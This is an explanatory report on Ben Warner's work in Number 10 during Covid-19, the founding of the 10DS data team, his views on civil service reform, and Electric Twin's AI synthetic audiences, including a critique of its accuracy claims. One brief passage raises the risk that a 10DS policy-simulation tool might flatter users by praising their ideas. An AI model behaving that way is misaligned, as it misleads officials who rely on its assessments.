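# Ben Warner on AI in the UK government and preparing for AGI

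## Warner's career and his part in the Covid-19 decisions of 2020

Ben Warner is a physicist turned data scientist who advised the UK Prime Minister's office, known as Number 10, from December 2019 to May 2021. He worked there during the Covid-19 pandemic, helped set up its data science team, 10DS, and later co-founded Electric Twin, a company that uses AI to predict how groups of people will answer questions. In interviews since then, he has given his views on how governments should use evidence and AI, and on the state's readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all intellectual work. The best evidence for what he did in office is his sworn testimony to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett.

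The *First Witness Statement of Ben Warner* (2023) describes his physics degree at Oxford and his doctorate at University College London, where he used a scanning tunnelling microscope to study the magnetism of single molecules. In September 2015 he went to ASI Data Science, later renamed Faculty, to learn machine learning for use in physics. His brother Marc had co-founded the company and ran it. Warner stayed and led a data science team from 2016. While at the company, he also worked as a data science consultant to Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the European Union.

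In September 2019 he moved to Hanbury Strategy, a consultancy, to work on polling. An election model credited to him from that period forecast 364 Conservative seats in December 2019, and the party won 365. The forecast was remarkably close, though one election is weak evidence of how a method would do over several. He does not mention the model in his statement, where he swears that he has never been involved with political parties.

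Warner started at Number 10 on 13 December 2019, the day after the election. Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's senior adviser, suggested the move because he thought Number 10 needed more expertise in data and analysis. Warner became a special adviser mainly because Number 10 could hire special advisers quickly. They are temporary civil servants who advise ministers and are exempt from the usual rule of political impartiality. He learned that his formal title was "Chief Adviser to the Prime Minister on Digital and Data" only in early 2021, from dealings with human resources. The title gives a misleading picture of his early work, much of which, in January 2020, was checking the analysis behind the HS2 railway.

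### The curve in Exercise Nimbus

The first Covid event in his calendar is Exercise Nimbus, on 12 February 2020, when ministers rehearsed decisions for a "reasonable worst case". Warner was an observer. The briefing pack set the scenario on 14 April and forecast 840,000 deaths over 16 weeks. According to the minutes, which counsel read out in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 06 November 2023* (2023), officials expected 33.5 million people to fall ill, 7.3 million of them in a single week in May. The pack put the fatality rate at 2.5% of those cases, which gives the forecast of 840,000 deaths.

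Warner bases his reading on one graph, in which cases rise to a single peak in May and then fall. He says an epidemic can fall because of restrictions on contact, immunity from a vaccine, or immunity from having caught the disease. The scenario has no vaccine and no lockdown, so cases fall because the virus is running out of people to infect.

That is characteristic of mitigation, the strategy of slowing the spread without stopping it. Suppression means reversing growth, so that infections fall to a low level and stay there. He thought the rest of the pack also suggested mitigation. Its questions for ministers were about hospital care and managing the dead, whereas those in a suppression plan would have been about testing, contact tracing and vaccines. A government planning to suppress would also have set its exercise in February or early March, when it still had to choose whether to lock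 down.

Warner himself says that none of this needs a large simulation. Suppose each infected person infects R others when nobody is immune. When only a fraction s of the population is still susceptible, each case infects R × s others. The epidemic stops growing when R × s falls to 1, after a share 1 − 1/R has caught the virus. For R = 2 that is half the country. People who are ill at that point still infect others, so the total keeps rising. The standard formula for the final share infected, z = 1 − e^(−Rz), gives about 80% for R = 2. At the end of February the government's planning assumption was that 80% would catch the virus and 1% of those would die, or more than half a million people. Counsel showed Warner an email of 25 January 2020 in which the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse had done a similar calculation and predicted "a completely overwhelmed health system". Woolhouse thought undergraduates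 could do it in minutes with a pocket calculator. Warner was almost certain that they were using the same equations.

The Nimbus exercise is limited evidence, because a worst-case exercise need not depict the policy a government intends to follow. Warner also told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that his reading of the graph was hindsight and that he could not remember what he had thought at the time, though he did remember thinking that the exercise had not seriously tested the government's plans. The slides for the 12 March meeting of COBR, the government's crisis committee, are better evidence. They also showed a single peak, and according to Warner they did not discuss suppression at all.

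### From SAGE to the whiteboard

Walking out of Nimbus, Warner suggested to Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, that he should come to meetings of the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Warner attended the next day, 13 February, and went to almost every meeting until he left government. He was there as an observer and government official, not as one of the group's scientific experts, and he estimates that he spoke perhaps ten times in 18 months.

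University groups did the epidemic modelling, among them Neil Ferguson's at Imperial College London and John Edmunds's at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Warner read the models, did rough calculations and passed the results to colleagues. Some accounts wrongly say that he led the modelling. He is "reasonably sure" that he neither oversaw nor commissioned any simulation in early March, though he may have pressed for someone to model stricter measures.

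His notebooks show that he grew alarmed well before the strategy changed. On 27 February he wrote that the health service was in desperate trouble in any scenario. On 8 March he noted that the peak would need 90,000 beds of one kind, when the NHS had 7,000 of that kind. Two days later Ferguson emailed him projections of 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day at the peak, and warned that the worst outcome would be to choose mitigation, find the consequences unacceptable and switch in the middle of a national crisis. Angela McLean, then chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence, told him much the same, saying that if the government chose mitigation, "the only way out is through".

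Warner then noticed that the planning figures understated the likely deaths, because they applied a fatality rate of 1% however many people were ill at once. When patients outnumber beds, people die from Covid, heart attacks and strokes that they would otherwise have survived. Deaths therefore jump when hospitals fill, so the death toll depends on the height of the peak as well as the total number infected. He put this to Ferguson on 13 March. He has no record of a reply but remembers Ferguson agreeing.

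SAGE met the same day and concluded that the country had more infections than it had thought, because its data lagged by five to seven days. Warner asked whether the planned measures were enough. He recalls Ferguson, Edmunds and Jeremy Farrar, the head of the Wellcome Trust, saying forcefully that they were not. Warner was sitting beside David Halpern, who ran the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to policy. Halpern had written "We are not ready" on a piece of paper. According to Halpern's evidence, reported by the Jersey Evening Post, Warner leaned over, crossed out "not ready" and wrote "f*****". The newspaper calls both men scientific advisers, but that was not Warner's job.

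That evening he took Cummings and two of the Prime Minister's officials, Imran Shafi and Stuart Glassborow, through the data. Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, joined them. On a whiteboard Warner drew a steep curve for an epidemic with no restrictions, a flatter single peak marked "our plan", and a wavy line, "Plan B", that stayed below NHS capacity. The reasoning in notes beside the graph was that no vaccine was likely in 2020, that a collapse of the NHS would double the death rate, and that preventing a collapse would probably require a lockdown.

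On Saturday 14 March, Cummings wheeled a second whiteboard with three graphs into Boris Johnson's office. The first projected that, with no restrictions, more than 100,000 people would die untreated in hospital corridors. The second showed the current plan, with a line branching off where the government would lock down anyway once hospitals were overwhelmed. Deaths would then rise for another two weeks. The third, "the Actual Plan", combined extra hospital capacity with a lockdown. Warner had drawn the opposite conclusion from Ferguson's warning, reasoning that if the government was going to switch strategy anyway, it should do so before the peak. Warner spoke first, and he remembers broad agreement, including from Johnson, to move from mitigation to suppression.

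On 15 March McLean sent SAGE a paper with almost the same graph as Warner's and the same conclusion. That day Vallance and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, also received Ferguson's modelling of measures strict enough for suppression. Warner knows of no earlier modelling of this kind, and he infers that Johnson would have lacked the evidence to choose between the strategies if anyone had asked him to before then.

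### Nine days to lockdown

The agreement on 14 March to suppress the virus was not a decision to lock down immediately. The document Warner was editing that morning called for a plan to lock down the country at 24 hours' notice. Later that morning he, his brother and the epidemiologist Laura Pimpin wrote in a briefing paper that the country would probably need restrictions like Wuhan's "within a month". Glassborow, who was in the room, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he did not recall a view that the country needed an immediate lockdown. He remembered agreement on stronger measures, sooner, which led to Johnson's advice on 16 March to work from home and avoid pubs, and then to further steps as the data came in. The two accounts are consistent if Warner argued successfully for suppression that weekend but left the date of a lockdown open.

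He then had to isolate at home from 16 or 17 March, and followed most of the next week by phone and email. On 19 March he made perhaps his best argument of the period. He said that deaths were the most reliable data, and that on their current trend intensive care would be overrun in 14 to 21 days. The effect of the existing measures would not show for two weeks. The government should therefore ask what evidence it could get by the next day that would justify waiting, rather than what evidence it needed to lock down. The lockdown came on 23 March.

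The Inquiry published its findings on these decisions in November 2025. Keir Starmer (2025), in the parliamentary record for *Thursday 20th November 2025*, summed up its verdict on the government's response as repeatedly "too little, too late". Most attention went to an estimate that locking down a week earlier could have saved 23,000 lives. Critics quoted in GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* objected that models are tools for exploring possibilities and cannot establish what would have happened. That is a fair objection to the exact number, but it weakens the finding of delay much less, because a week's delay matters a great deal when infections double every few days.

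A lockdown one week before 23 March would have begun on 16 March, two days after the whiteboard meeting. By that standard, Warner was still late, though ahead of most of the people around him. Graham Medley, one of the modellers, told the Inquiry it had become increasingly clear "throughout February" that the epidemic would overwhelm the NHS. Warner attended SAGE from the middle of that month and did not remember hearing this. He concludes that the government should have begun working on alternatives such as a lockdown after watching China, or at the latest northern Italy. He rejects the opposite criticism, that the first lockdown was a mistake. He argues that any government would have locked down once people were dying at home because they couldn't get a hospital bed, and that the country would then have suffered the harms of both strategies.

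### The dispute over SAGE, and Faculty's contracts

In April 2020 the Guardian revealed that Cummings and Warner had been attending SAGE meetings. Ministers were telling the public that they followed the science, and critics objected that the presence of two of the Prime Minister's political staff could compromise the scientists' independence. Scientists might soften their advice, or the public might suspect that they had. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, told the paper that such advice should be free of political bias. Downing Street replied that the two men went to understand the discussion better, and occasionally asked questions or offered help with problems in Whitehall, the central government departments and their civil servants. Warner still thinks he was right to go, because he needed to understand the advice and the evidence behind it.

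Warner's evidence gives a little support to both sides. He did more than listen on 13 March, when his question started a discussion that was recorded in the minutes. He told the Inquiry that he did not see himself as an extra channel from SAGE to Number 10, yet on 14 March he explained the science to Johnson at a meeting that, going by his list of those present, neither Vallance nor Whitty attended. But his question invited the scientists to say that the government's plan was failing, which is hardly what the critics feared, and McLean had already been using him to find out whether decision-makers understood what mitigation meant. The concern about political advisers at SAGE is reasonable in general, but in this case the influence seems to have run mostly from the scientists to the adviser.

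The questions about Faculty are harder to settle. In May 2020 the Guardian reported that the company had won at least seven government contracts, worth almost £1 million, in 18 months. It was also working on the NHS's Covid-19 data while Marc Warner ran it and his brother Ben advised the Prime Minister. Faculty said it had won its work through the proper procurement processes, and Ben Warner had left the company before he joined Number 10. But his statement describes Marc sharing slides critical of the government's strategy in early March, dining with him and Cummings on 12 and 13 March, and sitting in on Johnson's briefing on 14 March. The head of a government supplier therefore had access that few suppliers get, at a time when nobody was keeping much of a record, though this doesn't show how officials awarded any contract.

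### The autumn, and a graph that escaped

By September 2020 Warner was less involved, and he no longer agreed with the scientists about what to do. SAGE advocated a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to interrupt the spread. Warner did not strongly support it because he expected it to return infections to their level of about two weeks earlier, after which they would rise again. He preferred stringent measures the country could keep up all winter, such as working from home. In late October Cummings asked a room of officials whether anyone disagreed with a four-week lockdown. Only Warner did, and he said that it should be stricter and longer or they should not bother.

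In the same week, Warner built three slides to make the case for action, using projections of deaths from a working paper by SPI-M, SAGE's modelling subgroup. An official objected that neither SPI-M nor SAGE had approved the projections. Warner agreed in principle but defended their quality. On 31 October McLean told him that newer data implied slower spread, and he went into the Cabinet room and told Johnson that the peak could be about half as high. He left for the day believing that the graph would not be shown in public, but it appeared in that evening's press conference and the modellers were criticised for it. Warner, who had circulated the graph himself, calls this unfair to them and thinks someone should have redrawn it for Johnson as a shaded band between the highest and lowest predictions.

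### Cautions about models

Warner wanted more modelling in government but was wary of how people would use it. In his *Second Witness Statement of Ben Warner (Module 9)* (2025), he describes a teach-in on epidemic models that he arranged in May 2020, taught by Edmunds. He invited Mike Webb, a special adviser at the Treasury. Rishi Sunak, the Chancellor, came too. It was meant to show people across Whitehall how a model produces its figures and how far they can rely on those figures when making decisions.

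Warner was most uneasy about models that combine an epidemic with the economy. He thought the government should look for the set of restrictions that did the least economic and social harm while keeping R below 1, which requires knowing how each restriction affects both R and that harm. In June 2020 he told colleagues that they would need a combined model and suggested talking to a team that had started one. But in the same passage of the statement he warns against "scientificism", by which he seems to mean trusting a result because it looks scientific. He writes that forecasting is hard in either field alone, and he feared that officials would be "blindly led" by models whose uncertainty nobody knew.

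This seems to conflict with his complaint, in the first statement, that economic modelling was the biggest thing missing from decisions in the pandemic. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, disputed part of that. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the Treasury did plenty of useful modelling but could not estimate the cost of a lockdown, because nobody knew how people would have behaved without one. The view of Robert Harrison, who ran analysis for the government's Covid-19 Taskforce from October 2020, was close to Warner's. He told the Inquiry (2025) that he had never seen a combined model robust enough to support a decision. He had also just learned, from other witnesses' statements, that the Treasury had built a combined model in the summer of 2020 without telling him. Warner's complaint and his warning are compatible, because a model that outsiders cannot inspect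 is missing from the debate and also risky to rely on.

The "toy model" of January 2021 was a simple epidemic model that new staff at Number 10 had asked for, into which ministers and officials could type their own assumptions. Warner had resisted the idea because such a simple model would leave out complications that even SPI-M's experts struggled with, and so could mislead people. Harrison defended the model, saying it was meant to give newcomers a feel for how changes such as a faster vaccine rollout might change the course of the epidemic, and "absolutely not to inform decisions". Warner received repeated assurances of this, but it seemed to him that people were using the model for decisions anyway.

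On 25 January McLean emailed Warner that the Treasury had changed the model after she had checked it, and she did not know how. Civil Service World's *Science adviser sounded alarm over Treasury modelling, Covid Inquiry told* also reports a former economic adviser's insistence that the Treasury "shared freely". Warner did not accuse officials of deliberately misleading Sunak; he thought they lacked the expertise to give him the full range of information. In 2025 he told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the row was more visible than tense. Throughout, he preferred to put an expert who could answer questions in front of the politician, and on 21 January 2021 he had introduced McLean to the head of Sunak's private office.

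## Technical skill inside government: 10DS and the "intelligent customer"

Warner blamed the row over the toy model on a lack of expertise in the Treasury. He thought most of the centre of government had the same problem, and he wanted to make it an "intelligent customer", meaning an organisation with enough expertise to judge the technology and analysis that others offer it. An intelligent customer can still buy software or hire consultants, but its own staff can tell whether the product works and whether they asked for the right thing. While in office, he proposed a small digital and data team for the Treasury for this reason. He gave the same reason for founding 10DS in a July 2026 interview with Government Transformation Magazine, *Permission to go*.

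Officials use the word "data" for three different things: records, such as a list of positive tests; analysis of those records, such as an estimate of how fast infections were growing; and the infrastructure that carries both to the people who need them. People often said that Warner "led on data", which could have meant any of the three. A government can be good at one of these and bad at another. By September 2020 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) was running a survey that showed clearly how many people were infected. But the government did not know where they had caught the virus, so even a brilliant analyst could not have told ministers which restrictions worked.

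### Packs made by hand

Warner's argument starts with the lack of technical expertise in Number 10 when he arrived in December 2019. It had officials who worked on science and technology policy and an ordinary IT department, but no analysts, no specialists in science, data or technology, and nobody who could build software. He concluded that the Treasury and the Cabinet Office had much the same gap, based on the work they produced and the questions their officials asked in meetings. This is one adviser's impression, though he has some evidence for it, since the business department had to lend the Treasury a data scientist during the pandemic.

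The gap mattered most in the preparation of data packs, the sets of charts and tables that officials and ministers read before a meeting. Analysts put each pack together by hand, emailed it round and started on the next. Warner says they were working "hand to mouth". A software engineer could have written a program to fetch the latest figures and redraw the charts. Suppose a daily pack takes two analysts three hours each, or 42 hours a week. If an engineer spent 80 hours automating it, the analysts would be free for harder questions, and the time saved would exceed the engineer's work after about two weeks. These numbers are invented, but the pandemic lasted long enough that automation would have saved time under almost any realistic assumptions.

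Automation would have produced the packs faster, but it would not have fixed a bad one. On 29 April 2020 Warner told colleagues that the first pack on lifting the lockdown should not go to a minister, because its graphs were unreadable and some of its judgements had no evidence behind them. In his first statement, he complains that decision-makers too often got large packs of data that did not explain the situation. He also wanted "consensus statements", which would summarise the best current evidence on a question in a few sentences and be updated as it changed. Writing these takes time and skill, which is the better reason for using automation to free up analysts.

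Warner gives a good example of a harder question. In September 2020, care homes tested their staff weekly, and results could take four days. He asked whether it would be better to test everyone every other day with a quick test that was only 50% accurate. If that means the quick test catches half of infections, a rough comparison favours it. With a perfect weekly test, a newly infected worker would wait an average of 3.5 days for the next test and four more for the result, or 7.5 days in total. With the quick test, the worker would wait an average of one day for the first test and, because half of the tests miss, an average of two more days for one that catches the infection, or three days in total. The real advantage would be smaller, since a test that has missed someone once is more likely to miss them again.

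Warner complained that the government had given such a problem to a team staffed for ordinary policy work and supported by BCG consultants. He thought the testing strategy needed people who would do this kind of calculation before the government decided which tests to use, rather than a bigger team of the same kind.

Warner concedes that the civil service as a whole may have had enough skilled people during the pandemic, but writes that the government could not easily find them or move them to the urgent problems. The business department, for instance, had one of the more mature data science teams in Whitehall. If that is right, hiring specialists into Number 10 was only part of the answer. One of his "Six Projects to Transform Whitehall" was a reserve of staff who could move quickly to wherever the government needed them.

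### How 10DS began

Warner had already tried to improve officials' judgement through written guidance. While at Faculty he helped to write *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector*, which the Government Digital Service (GDS) and the Office for Artificial Intelligence published in 2019. It is now mostly of historical interest because it came out before officials had chatbots. In 2025 the government published a broader AI Playbook that covers much of the same ground. Guidance of this kind helps readers who already know roughly what to ask, but few people in Number 10 did.

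Around May 2020, Warner and Cummings agreed that Warner should step back from daily Covid work and concentrate on how government used data, including the new team. He set it up with several others, initially borrowing staff from the Prime Minister's implementation unit, the ONS and elsewhere. Ben Henshall helped the officials who coordinate emergencies build their Covid dashboard. Catherine Cutts, a data scientist from the private sector, joined on secondment and led much of the team's Covid work.

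By early June Warner had decided that the team needed a senior civil servant in charge. He thought he could do the job himself but shouldn't, because until an official ran the team, people would not rely on it or expect it to last. He had also just had an awkward time with the Joint Biosecurity Centre, a new body for spotting local outbreaks, which was hesitant when he offered to help design its systems. He suspected this was partly because a senior official there needed someone who could be held responsible for the work, and a special adviser from Number 10 could not be.

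Number 10 advertised the post in July at £135,000 a year. Guido Fawkes' *No 10 to beef up Cummings's data unit* (2021) quotes the advert, which listed four planned teams: data engineering, data science, "a skunkworks" for experimental projects, and a unit for detailed analysis. Laura Gilbert became the founding director in September 2020. Warner wanted her to build the team to her own vision, so he turned to data across the rest of government. Credit for 10DS therefore belongs to Gilbert as well as Warner.

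### What the team does now

10DS still uses Warner's phrase when recruiting. Its mission includes making sure that the Prime Minister and staff are "intelligent customers of analysis", according to its February job advert, *Senior Data Scientist* (2026). The team is small. In September 2024 a minister reported that it had 21 full-time-equivalent staff and a budget of £2.347 million for the year, in an answer published as UK Parliament's *10 Downing Street* (2024). The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) puts public spending on digital technology at over £26 billion a year, about 11,000 times 10DS's budget.

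Much of the team's influence comes through the Number 10 Innovation Fellowship, which brings technical people into government for up to a year. Warner remembers a pilot of around eight fellows. *Introducing the Number 10 Innovation Fellows* (2021), on the Digital People blog, describes an early fellow who went to the Department for Education after more than 20 years at Hewlett-Packard. By mid-2024 the programme had attracted 14 people, according to the No10 Innovation Fellowship's *Meet Our Fellows*. Keir Starmer's government set out to recruit 20 more, according to an Observer report carried by Magzter. The fellowship typically pays between £85,000 and £150,000, and candidates sit a technical test of about four hours.

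In *Rewiring the State* (2026), Eoin Mulgrew, who runs the fellowship, describes how it works. He says it recruits only from outside government and takes fewer than one applicant in a hundred. For simple problems, engineers sit with a team in Number 10, watch how it works and build it a tool, usually within a couple of weeks. For hard problems, such as backlogs in public services, fellows join a department for longer. One fellow, Harry Coppock, went to what is now the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests the most capable AI models, and led work on its testing software, Inspect. Fellows also made up most of the first technical team at the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for the public sector. The Incubator's staff and 10DS have worked with Google DeepMind on Extract, a tool that digitises old planning documents, including hand-drawn maps.

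Mulgrew's most persuasive example of the intelligent customer argument is about buying legal advice. The Cabinet Office was about to pay outside lawyers £1.5 million to analyse the entire UK statute book. Instead, one engineer spent a couple of weeks with the in-house lawyers and built a tool to do it. The outside firm's fee would have been almost two-thirds of the team's budget for 2024–25. New laws would also have made the firm's analysis out of date by the time it was finished, whereas the in-house lawyers can rerun theirs at any time. But Mulgrew did not compare the tool's accuracy with the lawyers', and described the talk as a recruitment pitch.

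The other figures mostly measure effort. In Government Transformation Magazine's *Transforming government through innovation*, Mulgrew reported 24,500 hours of technical training for over 1,000 civil servants in a year. That is a lot for such a small team, but it doesn't show whether ministers made better decisions, which was the purpose of 10DS. Outsiders would struggle to find out. When an MP asked for a list of the team's projects, the government named its training and data-sharing programmes but declined to discuss its policy work (UK Parliament, *10 Downing Street*, 2024).

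AI systems may soon replace the hand-made pack. In the summer of 2026, 10DS published an advert, *No10 AI Engineer*, for people to build systems that plan how to answer a question, gather the evidence, run the analysis and return a reasoned answer. The advert described keeping such systems reliable as an open research problem. Warner's argument becomes more important with these systems, because a mistake in a fluent answer is harder to spot than a bad chart. At Mulgrew's talk, someone asked whether 10DS's tool for simulating policies might just tell users that their ideas were excellent. Mulgrew called that "a very real risk" and said that the team tests for it before release and coaches the people who will use the tool.

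### Objections to a data unit in Number 10

The Institute for Government, a think tank, had doubts about the team before it had a director. In *A No10 data science unit could create more problems than it solves*, Lewis Lloyd welcomed the aim but argued that good data science needs good data. Departments held most of the government's records, often in old IT systems, and many of these records were incomplete or hard to share. Lloyd thought a few engineers in Number 10 would be "a drop in the information ocean" and would need experts in the departments to explain the limits of the data.

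Lloyd was largely right about this. Warner and his colleagues tried several ways to make it easier for departments to share data, but he admits they mostly didn't have the effect he had hoped for. He put more faith in a data platform that the ONS was building. Six years later, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee still found old and insecure systems across the public sector. A unit like 10DS can improve the analysis that reaches the Prime Minister, but it has much less power over records that belong to other organisations.

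The evidence on friction with departments is more favourable to 10DS. Lloyd warned that people become defensive when the challenge comes from outside their own group. Warner had seen this at the Joint Biosecurity Centre, which seems to be partly why 10DS placed its people inside other teams. He says the fellowship worked because officials with a hard problem could talk to someone technical whom both they and Number 10 trusted. But the team has also built a tool that Number 10 uses every day to check departments' progress reports and flag departments that are habitually too optimistic, which departments probably dislike.

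Lloyd also worried about public trust, because the information pack for the director's job did not discuss ethics. The 2026 advert improves on this by making responsible AI one of the engineer's main duties. But Mulgrew says that much of the work inside Number 10 is too sensitive to show. The public therefore has to trust that the team handles data and AI carefully.

### Warner's advice in 2026

In July 2026 Warner said that government should back its able officials "rather than adding another layer, another delivery unit, another process to check on processes". 10DS fits this advice a little awkwardly, since it is an extra unit at the centre and has built a tool for checking on other people's processes. He would presumably answer that fellows help officials do the work, while a delivery unit asks them for reports about it. Mulgrew admits that the fellowship is "a hack to get around the system"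 and will not change government by itself, and wants its exemptions on pay and hiring to become normal everywhere.

Warner's second proposal is to loosen the rules for buying from outside suppliers. He thinks these rules show that government has stopped trusting civil servants to spend their budgets well. In the first lockdown his team used emergency rules to get survey data on how the public was behaving, but by the second and third lockdowns it could no longer do so. When he worked on the Prime Minister's ten-point plan for green industry, he found that there was no survey data on many questions, and he was always told there was no time to get any.

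Warner has a commercial interest here, since Electric Twin sells an alternative to surveys and he says that selling to Whitehall is too difficult. But he was arguing for more expertise inside government long before he had anything to sell to it. The two arguments could also work against his company, because officials who can build their own tools need fewer suppliers, and an intelligent customer might examine Electric Twin's product and turn it down.

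There is also a good case for the rules. Officials are spending public money, and open competition makes it harder for them to favour people they know. Warner wants officials to have more freedom to build relationships with suppliers, but such relationships worried critics of Faculty's contracts in 2020. The government's purchase of the polling he helped to start that spring also led to a judicial review, where a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee is also worried that the public sector depends on a few large technology suppliers. Looser rules could let small companies in, or they could make it easier to keep buying from the same large ones. The outcome depends on how well the buyers understand what they are buying, so it would make sense to hire experts before relaxing the rules.

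Warner's third piece of advice was to bring science and technology into the heart of government. In July 2024 Labour moved GDS, which builds the government's online services and sets standards for them, from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The move was meant to make DSIT the government's centre of digital expertise (DSIT, 2024). Warner calls it "a mistake" because it put technology in "a small department with no levers of power".

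Andy Burnham's new government then did about half of this. It is splitting up DSIT, according to its fact sheet of 22 July 2026, *Machinery of Government changes*. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute go to the Cabinet Office, and a new AI Taskforce joins the Prime Minister's office. Science goes to the business department. GDS, the part Warner had complained about, goes to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which is little closer to the centre of power. Government Transformation Magazine suggested that Burnham might find an ally in Warner, but it had interviewed him before the announcement, so his remarks don't address the new arrangement.

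Heloise Dunlop takes the opposite view in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government. She accepts that DSIT lacked influence at first but thinks that Burnham should have given it more backing. Reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds and distract everyone involved. Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* reports that MPs on the science committee had already found that the 2024 move caused delays. Dunlop also points out that GDS struggled to modernise government when it was in the Cabinet Office. This suggests that being at the centre is not enough without a Prime Minister who keeps pushing, which is awkward for Warner.

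The new division of work was still unclear that autumn. The fact sheet assigns public-sector AI adoption to the Cabinet Office. But DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026), a chart from September, places the Government Chief AI Officer in GDS. The official profile *Emily Middleton* (2024), updated in October 2026, also lists public-sector AI adoption among the duties of Middleton, one of GDS's two directors general. One of these pages may be out of date, or two departments may both believe they are responsible for AI adoption.

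## Simulated populations: Electric Twin and testing policy before it is announced

Warner thinks the lack of survey data for the green industry plan was typical of decisions that reach Number 10, where advisers have little time to respond. In Kay-McClean's *How I work*, he says that a good study loses its value if it takes eight weeks and ministers have already decided. The Treasury has a further difficulty because news of its plans can move markets. Warner told Government Transformation Magazine that Treasury officials "just have to land things and hope they work". He exaggerates a little, since the Treasury consults openly on many tax changes, but it could hardly test a secret Budget measure in an online poll of 2,000 people.

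Electric Twin sells synthetic audiences, which are meant to avoid both problems. A synthetic audience is an AI model of a population that predicts how its members would answer a question. Warner founded the company with Alex Cooper, a former military commander who helped set up the UK's mass testing programme during the pandemic. Cooper is chief executive and Warner runs the technical side. By February 2026 the company had raised $14 million, including a $10 million round led by the venture capital firm Atomico, according to Tech.eu's *Electric Twin expands AI audience platform with $14M round* (2026).

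In an opinion poll, real people answer the question, and much of the error comes from who agrees to take part. A focus group brings a few real people together to talk, so it can reveal an objection that nobody had thought of. A synthetic audience predicts an answer from what people have said and done before, without new contact with anyone.

It is also very different from the epidemic models of 2020. Warner could do the basic epidemic calculation by hand, and anyone who disagreed could dispute the value of R. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers and no short equation, so users mostly have to judge it by comparing its predictions with real answers.

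### Complicated and complex problems

More broadly, Warner hopes AI will help people move from "mastering the complicated" to understanding complex problems. A complicated problem has many parts, but an engineer can study them one at a time. In a complex problem, the behaviour comes from how the parts affect each other. His example is a murmuration of swallows, which can't be understood by studying one bird because a swallow on its own just flies in a straight line. He considers obesity, mental health and climate change complex because they all depend on how people behave.

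Warner sees the pandemic the same way. In Cullen's *Future Tested First* (2025), he praises the ONS infection survey but says the government did not know how people would react to a policy, or which policies would produce the behaviour it needed.

The swallows are a good illustration but an awkward one for his product. If people behave like a flock, questioning simulated people one at a time will miss much of what shapes their behaviour, as ordinary surveys do. Whether someone stayed at home in March 2020 depended partly on what their employer and neighbours were doing and what was on the news. Nothing in Electric Twin's public descriptions suggests that its simulated people influence one another, so it seems to offer a faster survey rather than a model of how people behave as a group.

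### How Electric Twin builds and queries an audience

The best-documented customer is The Times. Digiday's *How The Times is using AI to model synthetic focus groups* reports that Electric Twin's staff sat with the newspaper's data and research teams for months. They started from a panel of readers drawn from its 642,000 subscribers, and built a second audience to represent news readers in Britain. Research Live's *Electric Twin and The Times partner on synthetic audiences* lists the inputs as reader panels, pared-down records of subscribers' behaviour, and industry figures on who reads which publication, and reports that the tool uses no personal data. Electric Twin combines such data with large language models and findings from social science.

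The Times then tested the model by holding back 10% of its own audience and comparing the model's predictions with those people's real answers. The model scored 0.918, or about 92%. Tracy Yaverbaun, the newspaper's general manager, put ordinary research at 93%.

Users then type in questions, much as they would with ChatGPT. Digiday's *WTF are synthetic audiences?* describes how they can question the whole audience, compare groups within it, or chat to a single persona, such as an older print reader in Wales. The Times tested about four names for a business podcast and chose "The Business", which did especially well with its target listeners.

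Electric Twin has published much less about how it turns a typed question into a percentage. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) describes one method. ExploraTwin has a language model answer a whole questionnaire as one particular person, then repeats this for every person in the sample. If a later question depends on an earlier answer, the software runs the survey in stages and gives the model that person's earlier answers. Electric Twin may do something similar, or it may ask the model for percentages directly and then correct them. It has not made clear publicly which method it uses, or how much weight it gives the client's data relative to the language model's existing assumptions.

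Cummins (2025) tried 252 defensible ways of setting up a simulated sample and found that a few decisions could greatly change how well it matched human data. Good results from one system are therefore weak evidence about another. A department that wanted to be an intelligent customer would have to test Electric Twin on its own questions, using answers the company had never seen.

### What "96% accurate" measures

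Electric Twin claims to be 96% accurate and 100,000 times faster than a survey. Earlier in 2026 BusinessCloud reported 95% and 10,000 times. The change in speed makes little practical difference, since it would cut a two-week survey to 12 seconds rather than two minutes. The Current's *How The Times is using AI-generated audiences to reshape media planning* quotes Charlie Celino, a director at News UK, which owns The Times, who gave a more modest estimate of "around a 10x saving" in time and resources.

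The accuracy figure needs more care. The company's entry in a trade directory, Greenbook's *Electric Twin*, gives it as "up to 96% (1-MAE)". MAE stands for mean absolute error. For each possible answer, take the gap between the predicted share of people and the real share, ignore whether it is too high or too low, and average the gaps:

MAE = (|q₁ − p₁| + … + |qₙ − pₙ|) / n

Here p is the real share, q is the predicted share and n is the number of answers. A score of 96% means that the predictions are off by four percentage points on average, not that the model predicts 96% of people correctly or gives correct advice 96% of the time.

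Suppose that 52% of the public support policy A and 48% support policy B, and that the model predicts 50% and 51%. It is within three points on both, and its score of 97.5% is higher than the company's headline figure, but it wrongly puts B ahead. This hardly matters for a choice between two big policies that are almost equally popular. But officials often want to compare close variants, such as two versions of a letter, where the real difference may be only a few points.

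Someone who tests 200 slogans and picks the highest scorer will tend to pick one that the model overrates, and this danger grows with the number of options tested. Electric Twin's subscription lets customers ask as many questions as they like.

A high score can also be easy to get. If a question has five possible answers, chosen by 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people, someone who knows nothing and guesses 20% for each will miss by an average of six percentage points and score 94%. Whether 96% is impressive therefore depends on the questions, and a buyer should ask what a blind guess would have scored.

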